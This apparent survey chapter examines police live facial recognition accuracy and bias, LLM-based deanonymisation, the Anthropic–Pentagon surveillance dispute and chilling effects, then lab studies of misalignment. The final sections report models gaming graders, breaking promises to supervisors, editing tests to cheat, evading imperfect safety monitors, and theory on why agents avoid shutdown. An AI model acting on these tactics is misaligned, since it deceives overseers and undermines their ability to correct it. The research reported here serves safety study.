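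The threshold affects two measures of accuracy. The true positive identification rate is the share of people on the watchlist whom the system recognises when they pass. The false positive identification rate is the share of people not on the watchlist for whom it raises an alert. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) measured both for the software that Essex uses. The laboratory reused footage from 2022, in which 401 actors and police cadets walked past cameras in London and Cardiff about 4,000 times in total. It compared the faces in the footage with a watchlist of the participants' photographs and about 180,000 police custody images. To count false alerts, it removed the participants' photographs from the watchlist and ran the footage again.

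| Threshold | True positive identification rate | False alerts in the test | False positive identification rate, 180,000 images | Predicted for 18,000 images | Predicted for 1,800 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 48 | 1.20% | 1 in 830 | 1 in 8,300 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 21 | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 | 1 in 19,000 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 7 | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 | 1 in 57,000 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |
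| 63 | 83.1% | 0 | 0% | Under 1 in 20,000 | Under 1 in 100,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 55 to 50 would catch about 2 more of every 100 watchlisted people who walk past, but would triple the false alerts. The size of the watchlist matters too, because every extra image is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone. The laboratory assumes that false alerts rise in proportion:

rate with N images ≈ rate with 180,000 images × N ÷ 180,000

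Essex Police's watchlists have averaged about 2,000 images. With 180,000 images, the false alert rate at threshold 55 would be about 1 in 570, or about 60 false alerts in a typical Essex deployment of 34,000 faces. The low error rates that police forces advertise therefore depend on short watchlists. A force looking for everyone with a criminal record would need better software or would have to stop many more innocent people.

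### Why the two tests disagree

In the other test, Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey of the University of Cambridge sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. They published the results in March 2026 as *Live Facial Recognition: Accuracy, Watchlists, and Deterrence*. At threshold 55, the system recognised only 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups. *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), written by the Essex officer who authorises deployments, describes the gap as ten more Black people than White people recognised out of 100 of each.

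The National Physical Laboratory found a rate of 89% and no significant difference between groups. Different conditions probably explain the difference in overall rates. The laboratory's participants walked past on bright summer days and were told not to look down at their phones. Their watchlist photographs were police-standard portraits taken the same day, whereas real ones can be years old. Even in these tests, the rate ranged from 84% on one day in Oxford Street to 93% at Piccadilly Circus.

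A small check by Essex Police fits the Cambridge figure better. After a deployment in Southend in October 2024, the force reran the footage with the match threshold lowered from 55 to 40. The live system had raised four correct alerts, and the rerun found four more people who seemed to be on the watchlist, although the force could not be certain. If they were, the live system missed at least half of the people on the watchlist who appeared in the footage.

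The findings about ethnicity are also compatible. In the laboratory's test, the system recognised Black participants 90.8% of the time and White participants 87.6% of the time. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for this gap of about −1 to +7 percentage points, which is consistent with no difference or a fairly large one. A gap is also harder to detect when the system recognises almost everyone. In poor conditions, more scores fall close to the threshold, so a slight tendency to score one group higher can affect whether many more people are recognised. That would explain why Cambridge found a larger gap, though neither test was set up to check this. However, more Black participants attended on the Piccadilly Circus day, when recognition was best, which accounts for some of the laboratory's gap.

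### When better recognition is unfair

Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender passing the Essex cameras was more likely to be identified if they were Black. This differs from the usual complaint about facial recognition, which is that it misidentifies Black people. To use invented numbers, if 1,000 Black and 1,000 White people on the watchlist each walked past once, the system might recognise 57% of the Black people and 47% of the White people. Officers would then get 570 chances to arrest a Black suspect and 470 to arrest a White one, even though equal numbers were wanted.

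The extra recognition can mean that the police enforce the law more strictly against one group, even if they were entitled to arrest all 570 suspects and wronged none of them individually. The victims of White suspects who walk past unnoticed lose out too. The difference could also reinforce itself, because arrests influence crime statistics and police use those statistics to build watchlists.

Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* says that the force reviewed its past deployments and found no disparity after an alert, a stop or an arrest. This does not rebut the Cambridge finding, because the review included only people the system recognised. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, recorded that the force cannot determine whom the algorithm missed. The force also does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists, so it cannot calculate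 a recognition rate for each ethnic group.

Essex Police also says that neither test found disproportionate false identification, which is too strong. Wilding and Booth report that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If ethnicity made no difference, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. In the laboratory's test, all seven false alerts at threshold 55 came from three people, none of them White, and three people are too few to compare groups. At threshold 40, enough people triggered false alerts to make the comparison, and the false positive identification rate was 10.2% for Black women and 0.2% for White women. The laboratory called the system equitable at 55 because it found no statistically significant variation, but its test had little chance of detecting any at that threshold. The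 Guardian's *Expert rejects Met police claim that study backs bias-free live facial recognition* (2025) reported the same objection to the Metropolitan Police's claims about its own software.

### The pause and the decision to stay at 55

Essex Police stopped deploying the system on August 26, 2025. The force told reporters it paused because of the potential bias, but Jennings also attributes the pause to three false alerts in nine days. The first came from a tiny image that the software should have rejected. The second scored 55.19, barely above the threshold. The third matched a passer-by to a missing child with a score of 75.46, so even a threshold of 63, at which the laboratory saw no false alerts, would not have prevented it. On its website, the force blames poor-quality images for every false alert so far. But Jennings describes the second image as of reasonable quality, and the third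 file was more than twice the recommended size, though it showed the child from the side.

The supplier, Corsight, changed the software to reject small images and says it has reduced the gap in recognition between groups. The Cambridge researchers had recommended a lower threshold, which might narrow that gap further. Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser, saw little benefit. He calculated that if police lowered the threshold to 51, the software would recognise 1.7% more people but false alarms would rise by 0.23%.

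The 0.23% seems to be based on 180,000 images, so the figure for Essex should be about 90 times smaller. His advice still makes sense because few passers-by are wanted. At the laboratory's rates, an average Essex deployment would produce about 0.9 extra false alerts and only 0.1 extra correct ones. The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026.

### Predicted and reported false alerts

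Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the supplier's figures for the first 22 deployments after the pause. The system scanned 353,000 faces and raised 173 alerts, which led to 143 stops and 57 arrests. The supplier reports no false matches, whereas the laboratory's rates predict some:

353,000 ÷ 5,700 ≈ 62 false alerts with 18,000 images

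353,000 ÷ 57,000 ≈ 6 false alerts with 1,800 images

The watchlists that Essex Police has published since April held about 1,900 to 2,600 images, so the relevant prediction is between six and nine. If six were the true average, chance would produce none only about 0.2% of the time. Before the pause, the gap was just as striking. The same method predicts about 50 false alerts for the 2,586,230 faces that Jennings reports, and the force recorded four. (The force's website gives a total of just over 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments. That is probably a mistake, as the Southend deployment alone scanned 39,401.)

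Part of the explanation may be that the laboratory's rate is very uncertain. It is based on three people, and its margin of error runs from zero to more than twice the estimate.

The crowd in Essex is also different. Over a quarter of the laboratory's participants were Black and about a quarter were Asian, while most people in Essex are White, and no White participant caused a false alert at threshold 55. Suppose that 90% of passers-by are White, 5% Asian and 5% Black. Using the laboratory's rates for each group, the overall rate with 180,000 images would be

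0.90 × 0% + 0.05 × 0.10% + 0.05 × 0.54% ≈ 0.03%,

about a fifth of the original 0.17%. The prediction for the 353,000 faces would fall from six to about one, and a report of none would be unremarkable. In that case, Essex's good record might not carry over to a more diverse city with the same software.

Essex Police may also have missed some errors. It counts an alert as false only if the operator or an officer establishes that it was, and 30 of the 173 alerts did not lead to a stop. Officers may have been busy or lost sight of the person, but nobody checked those people's identities in the street. The force's figures for one deployment also list an incorrect intervention alongside zero incorrect alerts, with no explanation. If all 30 unchecked alerts were wrong, 17% of alerts pointed to the wrong person. The false positive identification rate would then be about 1 in 12,000, still far better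 than the 1 in 1,000 suggested by national police guidance. Even this worst case is a big improvement on the Metropolitan Police's early trials, in which researchers found that only eight of 42 matches were correct (Thompson, 2019, *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*).

### Effects on crime

The most prominent claim that live facial recognition reduces crime comes from Croydon in south London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* describes a trial of fixed street cameras from October 2025 to March 2026. More than 470,000 people walked past the cameras, and the force made 173 arrests, with one false alert. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same period a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were down by 21%. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police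 using facial recognition technology* (2026) repeats these figures.

Some of the arrests might never have happened without the cameras, such as that of a woman who had been at large for more than 20 years. The fall in crime is much weaker evidence that the cameras work, because the force gave no comparison area. If crime in similar town centres had fallen by a hypothetical 8% over the same period, the cameras would account for at most 2.5 percentage points of the 10.5% fall. The police chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and crime often falls back after an unusually bad year. They also sent extra officers to every deployment, and those officers could have deterred crime without any cameras.

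The cameras were on for about 100 hours, or roughly 2% of the six-month trial, based on 173 arrests at a rate of one every 35 minutes. To cut crime over the whole period by a tenth, the deployments would have needed a strong effect that continued while the cameras were off. That could have happened if the police took a few very active offenders off the streets, but nobody has shown that they did.

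Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that opposes the technology, says the Cambridge researchers found no noticeable effect on crime in Essex during or after deployments. Essex used vans that moved around, so this does not rule out an effect from repeated deployments on the same street. But it does make the Croydon figure look less reliable as an estimate of live facial recognition's effect.

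Two American studies of police facial recognition seem to conflict on racial disparities in arrests. *Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* (2025) used data on 268 cities from 1997 to 2020 to compare changes in cities that adopted the technology at different times. It found less felony violence and homicide after adoption, and no added racial disparity in arrests for violent offences. An earlier study of 1,136 cities by Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found wider racial disparities in arrests where the police used facial recognition.

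Both results could be correct, because disparities could grow in arrests for minor offences, where officers have more discretion, without growing in arrests for violent ones. The study of 268 cities deserves more weight because it used difference-in-differences, which removes lasting differences between cities. Simply comparing cities with and without the technology may reflect differences that existed before police adopted it. Both studies provide little evidence about live facial recognition in England, because American police have mostly used the software to search stored images.

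### Wrongful arrests from stored images

The Metropolitan Police says it has never arrested anyone as a result of a false alert from its live system. The known wrongful arrests come from searches of stored images, in which officers search a database for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect. Wilding and Booth describe a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city 100 miles away that he had never visited. The software had confused him with another person of South Asian heritage.

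Searching stored images is riskier than live recognition. The picture often comes from a poor security camera, and the database may hold millions of faces, so it is likely to include someone who looks like the suspect. After a live alert, officers can compare the person in front of them with the watchlist photograph and ask for identification. Officers following up a match from a stored image may arrive at someone's home already convinced they have the right person, with only a blurry picture to check against.

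*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) cites a count by the Innocence Project, an American group that works to free wrongly convicted people, of at least seven confirmed misidentifications that led to wrongful accusations. Six were of Black people. The count includes only cases that came to light, and calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches. In December 2025, the Home Office identified bias in the algorithm that British police use to search their national database. It says a replacement that it describes as accurate and unbiased will be available to forces in 2027.

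### The 2026 court ruling and the planned law

A facial recognition alert can cause harm even when it doesn't lead to an arrest. In February 2024, the Metropolitan Police's system matched Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026), officers stopped and questioned him near London Bridge and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, then challenged the force's policy in court.

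The challengers lost in April 2026. The judges held that the policy sets clear enough limits on where officers can use the system and whom they can look for. They noted that it also requires officers to consider whether a deployment would discourage lawful protest. Discouraging protest is the use that matters most in the Chinese evidence. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police because its policy lacked such clear limits.

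The ruling is not a general approval of live facial recognition, because Thompson and Carlo argued only that the policy left officers too much discretion. They did not argue that using the technology was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty, and the court refused to admit expert reports on how effective the technology was and how much of London it could cover. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. In a future case on proportionality, a court could consider, for example, whether one arrest justifies scanning about 2,700 faces, as in Croydon, or 21,600, as in Essex before the pause.

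England still has no law written specifically for police facial recognition. On November 4, 2026, the Home Office promised one, along with mandatory bias testing, a statutory code of practice, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomed the plans but asked how the law would define a proportionate use and whether the watchdog would have enough money. The government had not put the bill before Parliament when the statement came out on November 17.

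The police are expanding their use of live facial recognition without waiting for the law. In January 2026 the Home Office announced that the number of camera vans would increase from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*. In June, the Metropolitan Police's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* cited the fall in crime in Croydon as a reason to put fixed cameras in the West End by December.

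## Language models that search and link personal data

Cameras collect information about people in public places. Governments and companies also hold huge amounts of text and other records about what people do elsewhere. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can read these records.

### The argument from analysts' time

To find out who runs an anonymous account, an investigator reads its posts, guesses the writer's job and city, and checks the guesses against public records. This can take hours, so agencies reserve it for important targets, which gives everyone else some protection. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) call this protection "practical obscurity" and argue that language models remove it.

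If an agency's analysts needed three hours to investigate each person, investigating a million people would take 3 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,700 analysts. Lermen and colleagues' AI agent cost between $1 and $4 per person, so using it for the same job would cost at most $4 million.

The prediction of mass surveillance depends on several premises. The agency must have the data and be allowed to use them, models must link the data accurately and cheaply, and someone must decide to use the models for surveillance. Researchers have tested accuracy and cost, but have done much less to test the premise that analysts' time is the main limit. Chinese police forces bought plenty of surveillance technology but still had trouble connecting it. Acting on the results also takes time, because if a model names 100,000 suspects, officers have to check them all.

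### Finding the person behind an account

Deanonymisation, or working out who is behind anonymous data, is older than language models. Latanya Sweeney showed that postal code, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of Americans. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. These methods needed data organised in tables. In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues showed that language models could infer a person's location, occupation and income from ordinary online posts, mostly using clues that a skilled investigator would also notice.

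Lermen and colleagues tested whether a language model could name people, rather than only guess their traits. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. A model removed names, links and other direct identifiers from a summary of each user's posts, and an agent with web search then tried to identify the user. It named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no answer for nearly all the others. Its recall, the share of users it identified correctly, was 67%, and its precision, the share of its identifications that were correct, was 90%.

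The researchers also tested the agent on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. They judged that it identified nine of the scientists correctly and two wrongly, but they could not fully verify this.

In a larger test, models searched about 89,000 Hacker News accounts for those belonging to the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. The models summarised the accounts, shortlisted the most similar ones, compared them, and rated their confidence in the best match. Accepting only the most confident matches means that a larger share of them are correct, but more of the true matches are missed.

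| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Most similar account, with no further comparison | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Shortlist compared by reasoning models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

A few more wrong matches would have lowered the 45.1% figure considerably, because it represents 445 correct matches and 99% precision allows only four wrong ones alongside them. Elsewhere in the paper, Lermen and colleagues report 33.0% for the same precision and number of candidates.

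Recall also falls as the number of candidates grows. At 90% precision, it was 68.3% with 1,000 candidates and 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to the results:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Every tenfold increase in candidates therefore lowers recall by about 9 percentage points. The formula predicts a recall of 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million, but the test included no more than 89,000.

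People who write more are much easier to find. In another test, the researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles each and tried to match them. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of users who mentioned only one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who mentioned at least ten.

### Why real searches would be harder

People who link to their LinkedIn page are not trying to hide, so these tests probably overstate how many careful users a model could identify. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be no higher for other people. Even if they are right, a larger share of the identifications could be wrong. If the agent correctly identified only 10% of careful users and still named the wrong person for 7%, about four in ten of its identifications would be wrong. The operator could lower that share by accepting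 only more confident answers, but would then identify even fewer people.

The main tests also guaranteed that everyone the models looked for had a matching account. An agency looking for its critics' secret accounts would have no such guarantee. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this:

precision = πT ÷ (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of people who have a matching account. Of those people, T is the share the system matches correctly and M is the share it matches to the wrong account. F is the share of people *without* a matching account whom the system links to an account anyway, much like the false positive identification rate in facial recognition. With invented values of 50% for T, 5% for M and 1% for F, precision is 91% if everyone has a matching account. If only one person in 100 has one, precision falls to 32%, so most of the links the system makes are wrong.

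Lermen and colleagues estimate that a stricter confidence threshold would still give 9% recall at 90% precision, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match. This estimate deserves little weight because it requires the rate of false matches among people without a match to be about one in a million, and the researchers tested only 5,000 such people. Even if they had found no false matches in that group, the true rate could still be one in 1,700, which would put precision under 2%.

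Language models add less when the data are already in tables. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the Netflix test with very little information about each person. AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. More worryingly, the agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked, so an analyst could expose someone by accident.

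Removing identifying details from text can still help. Alex Nyffenegger and colleagues found in 2024 that the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions, although current models are much more capable. *AgentDoxx* (2026) points out that earlier evaluations of AI tools for anonymising text tested them only against models without web search, so those results may be too optimistic.

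### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

All these experiments used public posts, published interviews or research datasets. Governments have much richer data. In early 2026, a public dispute broke out over whether the US military could use Claude to analyse data on Americans.

Anthropic's contracts with the US Department of Defense prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered in January that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term.

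Anthropic refused on February 26. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values (*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, 2026). He argued that AI could assemble scattered, harmless-looking records into a full picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not yet adapted to this.

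The Department had said publicly that it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance, according to Fortune (2026). One official described the dispute as being about who makes military decisions, writing that the Department would not let any company "dictate the terms" (post quoted in Free Press Journal).

Both sides could have been sincere, because a lot of surveillance is legal. Amodei wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. He was a party to the dispute, but at least one agency had read the law similarly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think this ruling covered data it bought. Under an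 "any lawful use" clause, the Department could therefore have used Claude to analyse purchased records of millions of Americans, and might not have called this mass surveillance.

A separate law, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies. This includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and agencies search these messages without a warrant. The law lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection can continue until March 2027 because a court had already approved it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026). In early December, Congress was still arguing over whether to require a warrant when it renews the law (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026)).

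In March, Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the Department ordered its removal within 180 days. Anthropic challenged this in two courts. Over the summer, a federal judge in California found that the Department had illegally punished the company for its criticism. But on September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the Department considered authorised. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. On November 20, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

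The dispute is evidence of concern and possibly of demand, but it does not measure harm. The Department may have wanted to search purchased data, or it may have objected on principle to a supplier restricting its work. The contract terms and the September ruling do not show how many Americans, if any, the military has monitored with a language model.

### What people stop reading

Surveillance can also do harm when nobody misuses the data, if people avoid legal activities because they think someone is watching. The best-known measurement of this effect compares Wikipedia traffic before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet data on a huge scale. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, counted visits from January 2012 to August 2014 to 48 articles chosen from a government list of terrorism keywords, on subjects such as "dirty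 bomb" and "suicide attack". Average monthly views were 19.5% lower after the revelations than before. Citizen Lab's *Chilling Effects* (2016), a summary from the research group where Penney was a fellow, describes the fall as nearly 30%.

A before-and-after comparison could just reflect a decline that was already under way. Penney therefore also fitted a model that allows for earlier trends:

monthly views = starting level + trend × month + jump after June 2013 + change in trend × months since June 2013

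A negative jump means views dropped suddenly, and a negative change in trend means they then grew more slowly or fell. Penney found both and concluded that awareness of surveillance had deterred readers.

Wikipedia's parent organisation later used this work in a lawsuit against the NSA, and the US Justice Department hired a statistician to challenge it. Salzberg (2019), in *Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, found that readership of 35 of the 48 articles had peaked before May 2013. This is a weak objection, because a single news story can cause a peak at any time, and readership can still drop later for another reason.

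His point about the month before the revelations is stronger. Total views of the articles, excluding one on Hamas, peaked in April 2013, when the Boston Marathon bombing led people to read articles such as "jihad" and "ammonium nitrate". Interest would have faded by summer anyway, and in a model that allows only one break, in June, that decline could look like an effect of Snowden's revelations. When Salzberg moved the break to May, he found an effect there too. The comparison articles had also followed different trends before June, so they don't reliably show what would have happened without the revelations.

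In *Reply Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2019), Penney answered that individual articles are too noisy to judge by eye. He also showed that views of the four articles people had rated most privacy-sensitive rose until June and then fell. This pattern fits his theory, but it also fits a surge of interest after the Boston bombing, because one of the articles was "ammonium nitrate" and the other three were about bombs. Penney replaced the April figure for "ammonium nitrate" with an average of March and May and still found the pattern, which supports his theory but does not remove any effect of the bombing that lasted into May.

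The revelations may well have deterred some readers, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the effect may have been temporary. Salzberg found that average views between 2015 and 2018 were often about as high as in the peak months before June 2013. The later counts came from a different source, so a change in how Wikipedia counted views could explain some of the recovery.

Experiments avoid the problem of competing news events. In a 2016 experiment by Elizabeth Stoycheff, some participants read a reminder that the NSA monitors online activity before seeing a Facebook post about American airstrikes. The reminder made participants who thought such monitoring was justified less willing to voice an opinion they believed others did not share. She measured what participants said they would do, and a reminder just before a question may have a stronger effect than background knowledge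 of surveillance.

Neither study involved AI surveillance. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek came closer in 2024 with experiments in which either a person or an algorithm monitored people as they generated ideas. Those monitored by an algorithm performed worse and criticised the monitoring more. But this was a short work task, and people who dislike an algorithm judging their ideas might not stop reading about terrorism or criticising the government. The Chinese data on facial recognition and unrest do not show whether fear kept people at home. No study yet seems to have measured an effect of AI surveillance on what people read or say.

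## Laboratory tests of whether models pursue unintended goals

Most of the harms so far come from people using AI for their own ends. Sycophancy is an exception, because OpenAI did not intend its chatbot to flatter people and training produced the flattery anyway. Loss of control would be a far more serious version of the same problem. The theory behind it is older than chatbots. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any advanced AI system would protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers took steps to prevent it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012. The argument has three premises:

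1. Capable AI systems pursue goals, meaning that they choose actions that bring about particular outcomes in many different situations.
2. Training may give a system a goal that its developers did not intend, because they can only reward behaviour that looks right to them.
3. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it with more resources, and if nobody shuts it down.

If all three premises are true, a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to resist correction, and people could lose control of it if it had the opportunity to resist. The third premise is called instrumental convergence, because very different goals lead to the same means. A system built to prove theorems would prove more of them with more computers and none after being switched off, so it would have a reason to avoid shutdown even if it did not fear death.

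### A theorem about power

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave the third premise a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). In their model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state. A state's power is roughly the reward a perfect planner could collect from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the main result. If the futures open to the agent in one state include a copy of those open to it in another, the first state has more power under most ways of shuffling the rewards.

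The proof pairs up reward functions. If a reward function makes the smaller set of futures more valuable, swapping that set's rewards with those of its copy inside the larger set gives a reward function that makes the larger set more valuable. The larger set is therefore more valuable at least half the time.

In a simple example, an agent can end up switched off or in one of three states where it keeps running. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to these four states. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so an ideal agent would avoid it in the other 18, or three-quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves this three-quarters figure for a similar toy problem, where the original paper had proved only that the share was at least half. The share rises as the number of possible futures grows. In Pac-Man, perhaps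 only one in a million reward functions would make dying immediately the best option.

The theorem has limits as a forecast. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats a highly intelligent agent as one that always acts optimally, which no trained model does, although it later extends the theory to learned behaviour. The theorem also counts reward functions regardless of which ones developers would choose. A developer who rewards an agent for switching off on request has picked one of the 6 cases out of 24. And a model trained on a reward may not end up pursuing that reward, because training strengthens whatever habits happened to earn it.

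In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the third premise. Gallow found that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later. But Gallow found no general bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the three biases support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

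Turner and Gallow agree that an agent has reason to keep its options open, but they disagree about how much follows from that. An agent that tries to take over a data centre may gain options, but it also risks being discovered and shut down, which would leave it with none. For a weak system, cooperating could be the best way to keep options open, so the argument gives more reason to worry about systems that could expect a takeover to succeed.

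### How training could reward breaking the rules

The second premise is easier to test. During reinforcement learning, models attempt tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earned high scores. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) shows how this can favour rule-breaking when the monitor that penalises violations misses some of them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that finishing a task earns 1 point and that an agent finishes 40% of tasks if it follows the safety rules and 90% if it ignores them. The monitor catches 20% of violations and deducts 2 points for each:

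following the rules: 0.4

ignoring the rules: 0.9 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.5

Training would push the agent towards ignoring the rules. Raising the penalty to 3 points reduces what the agent earns by ignoring them to 0.3, which solves the problem until the agent gets better at avoiding detection. If the monitor then catches only 10% of violations, ignoring the rules earns 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, and more training makes the agent less safe. Baum adds that separate safety training may not help if the agent can recognize it, since the agent could learn to follow the rules only during that training.

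This theoretical argument about incentives doesn't show how often real training has this structure, or what a model trained this way has learned. Meinke (2026), who co-wrote the two studies discussed next, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*. *Reward-hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, as when a program learned to drive a boat in circles in a racing game because this earned points. *Reward-seeking* means working out what would score well and acting on it. The boat program was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a score. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward-hacking, for example if it decides not to cheat because a grader would probably notice. Such a model behaves well, but might stop if it concluded that nobody was checking.

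### Measuring reward-seeking in OpenAI's o3

A grader is an automated process that scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a model that does what its developers want. To tell them apart, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for misalignment, changed what models had learned about their graders. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) describe the work in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* and, more briefly, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

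They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at successive stages of one run of reinforcement learning. The run aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of fake memos, news articles and academic papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded a compact way of building lists in the programming language Python, called a list comprehension, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no example to imitate. Both then did programming tasks, and the researchers compared their style:

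grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. The researchers needed a conflict between parties because documents about a single party gave misleading results. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would therefore want them too, and used them.

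Højmark and colleagues repeated this for two other choices of style, quotation marks and error handling, and for every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. This required 36 copies of each version, 144 in total, which they tested on 14 sets of programming tasks. Before averaging, they converted shares into log-odds, ln(share ÷ (1 − share)), because a share already close to 0% or 100% cannot move much further in that direction.

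The average gap in the grader's favour grew between the earliest and latest versions, whether the grader was compared with users, the leadership or the European law. Gaps in pairs without the grader stayed small or changed much less, so a growing tendency to obey whatever the documents said doesn't fully explain the increase. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, and results were mixed on the other two.

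Style is harmless, so the researchers ran a second experiment on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then could finish its programming task only by using it. About 300 attempts in each condition gave these results:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing and leadership wanted honesty | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty and leadership wanted the task finished | Gap (points) |
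|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 |

Before it saw any of the documents, the late version broke its promise about 87% of the time. That rate barely changed when the model was told that the leadership demanded honesty but the grader rewarded finishing, while telling it that the grader rewarded honesty nearly ended the deception. A second test, in which the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

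### How far the o3 result can be trusted

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already leaned that way and the extra training was too weak to change that.

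The method also worked on two models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests of their code. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained them separately. For list comprehensions, the average grader gap was 86 points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that had developed a weaker tendency to cheat, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

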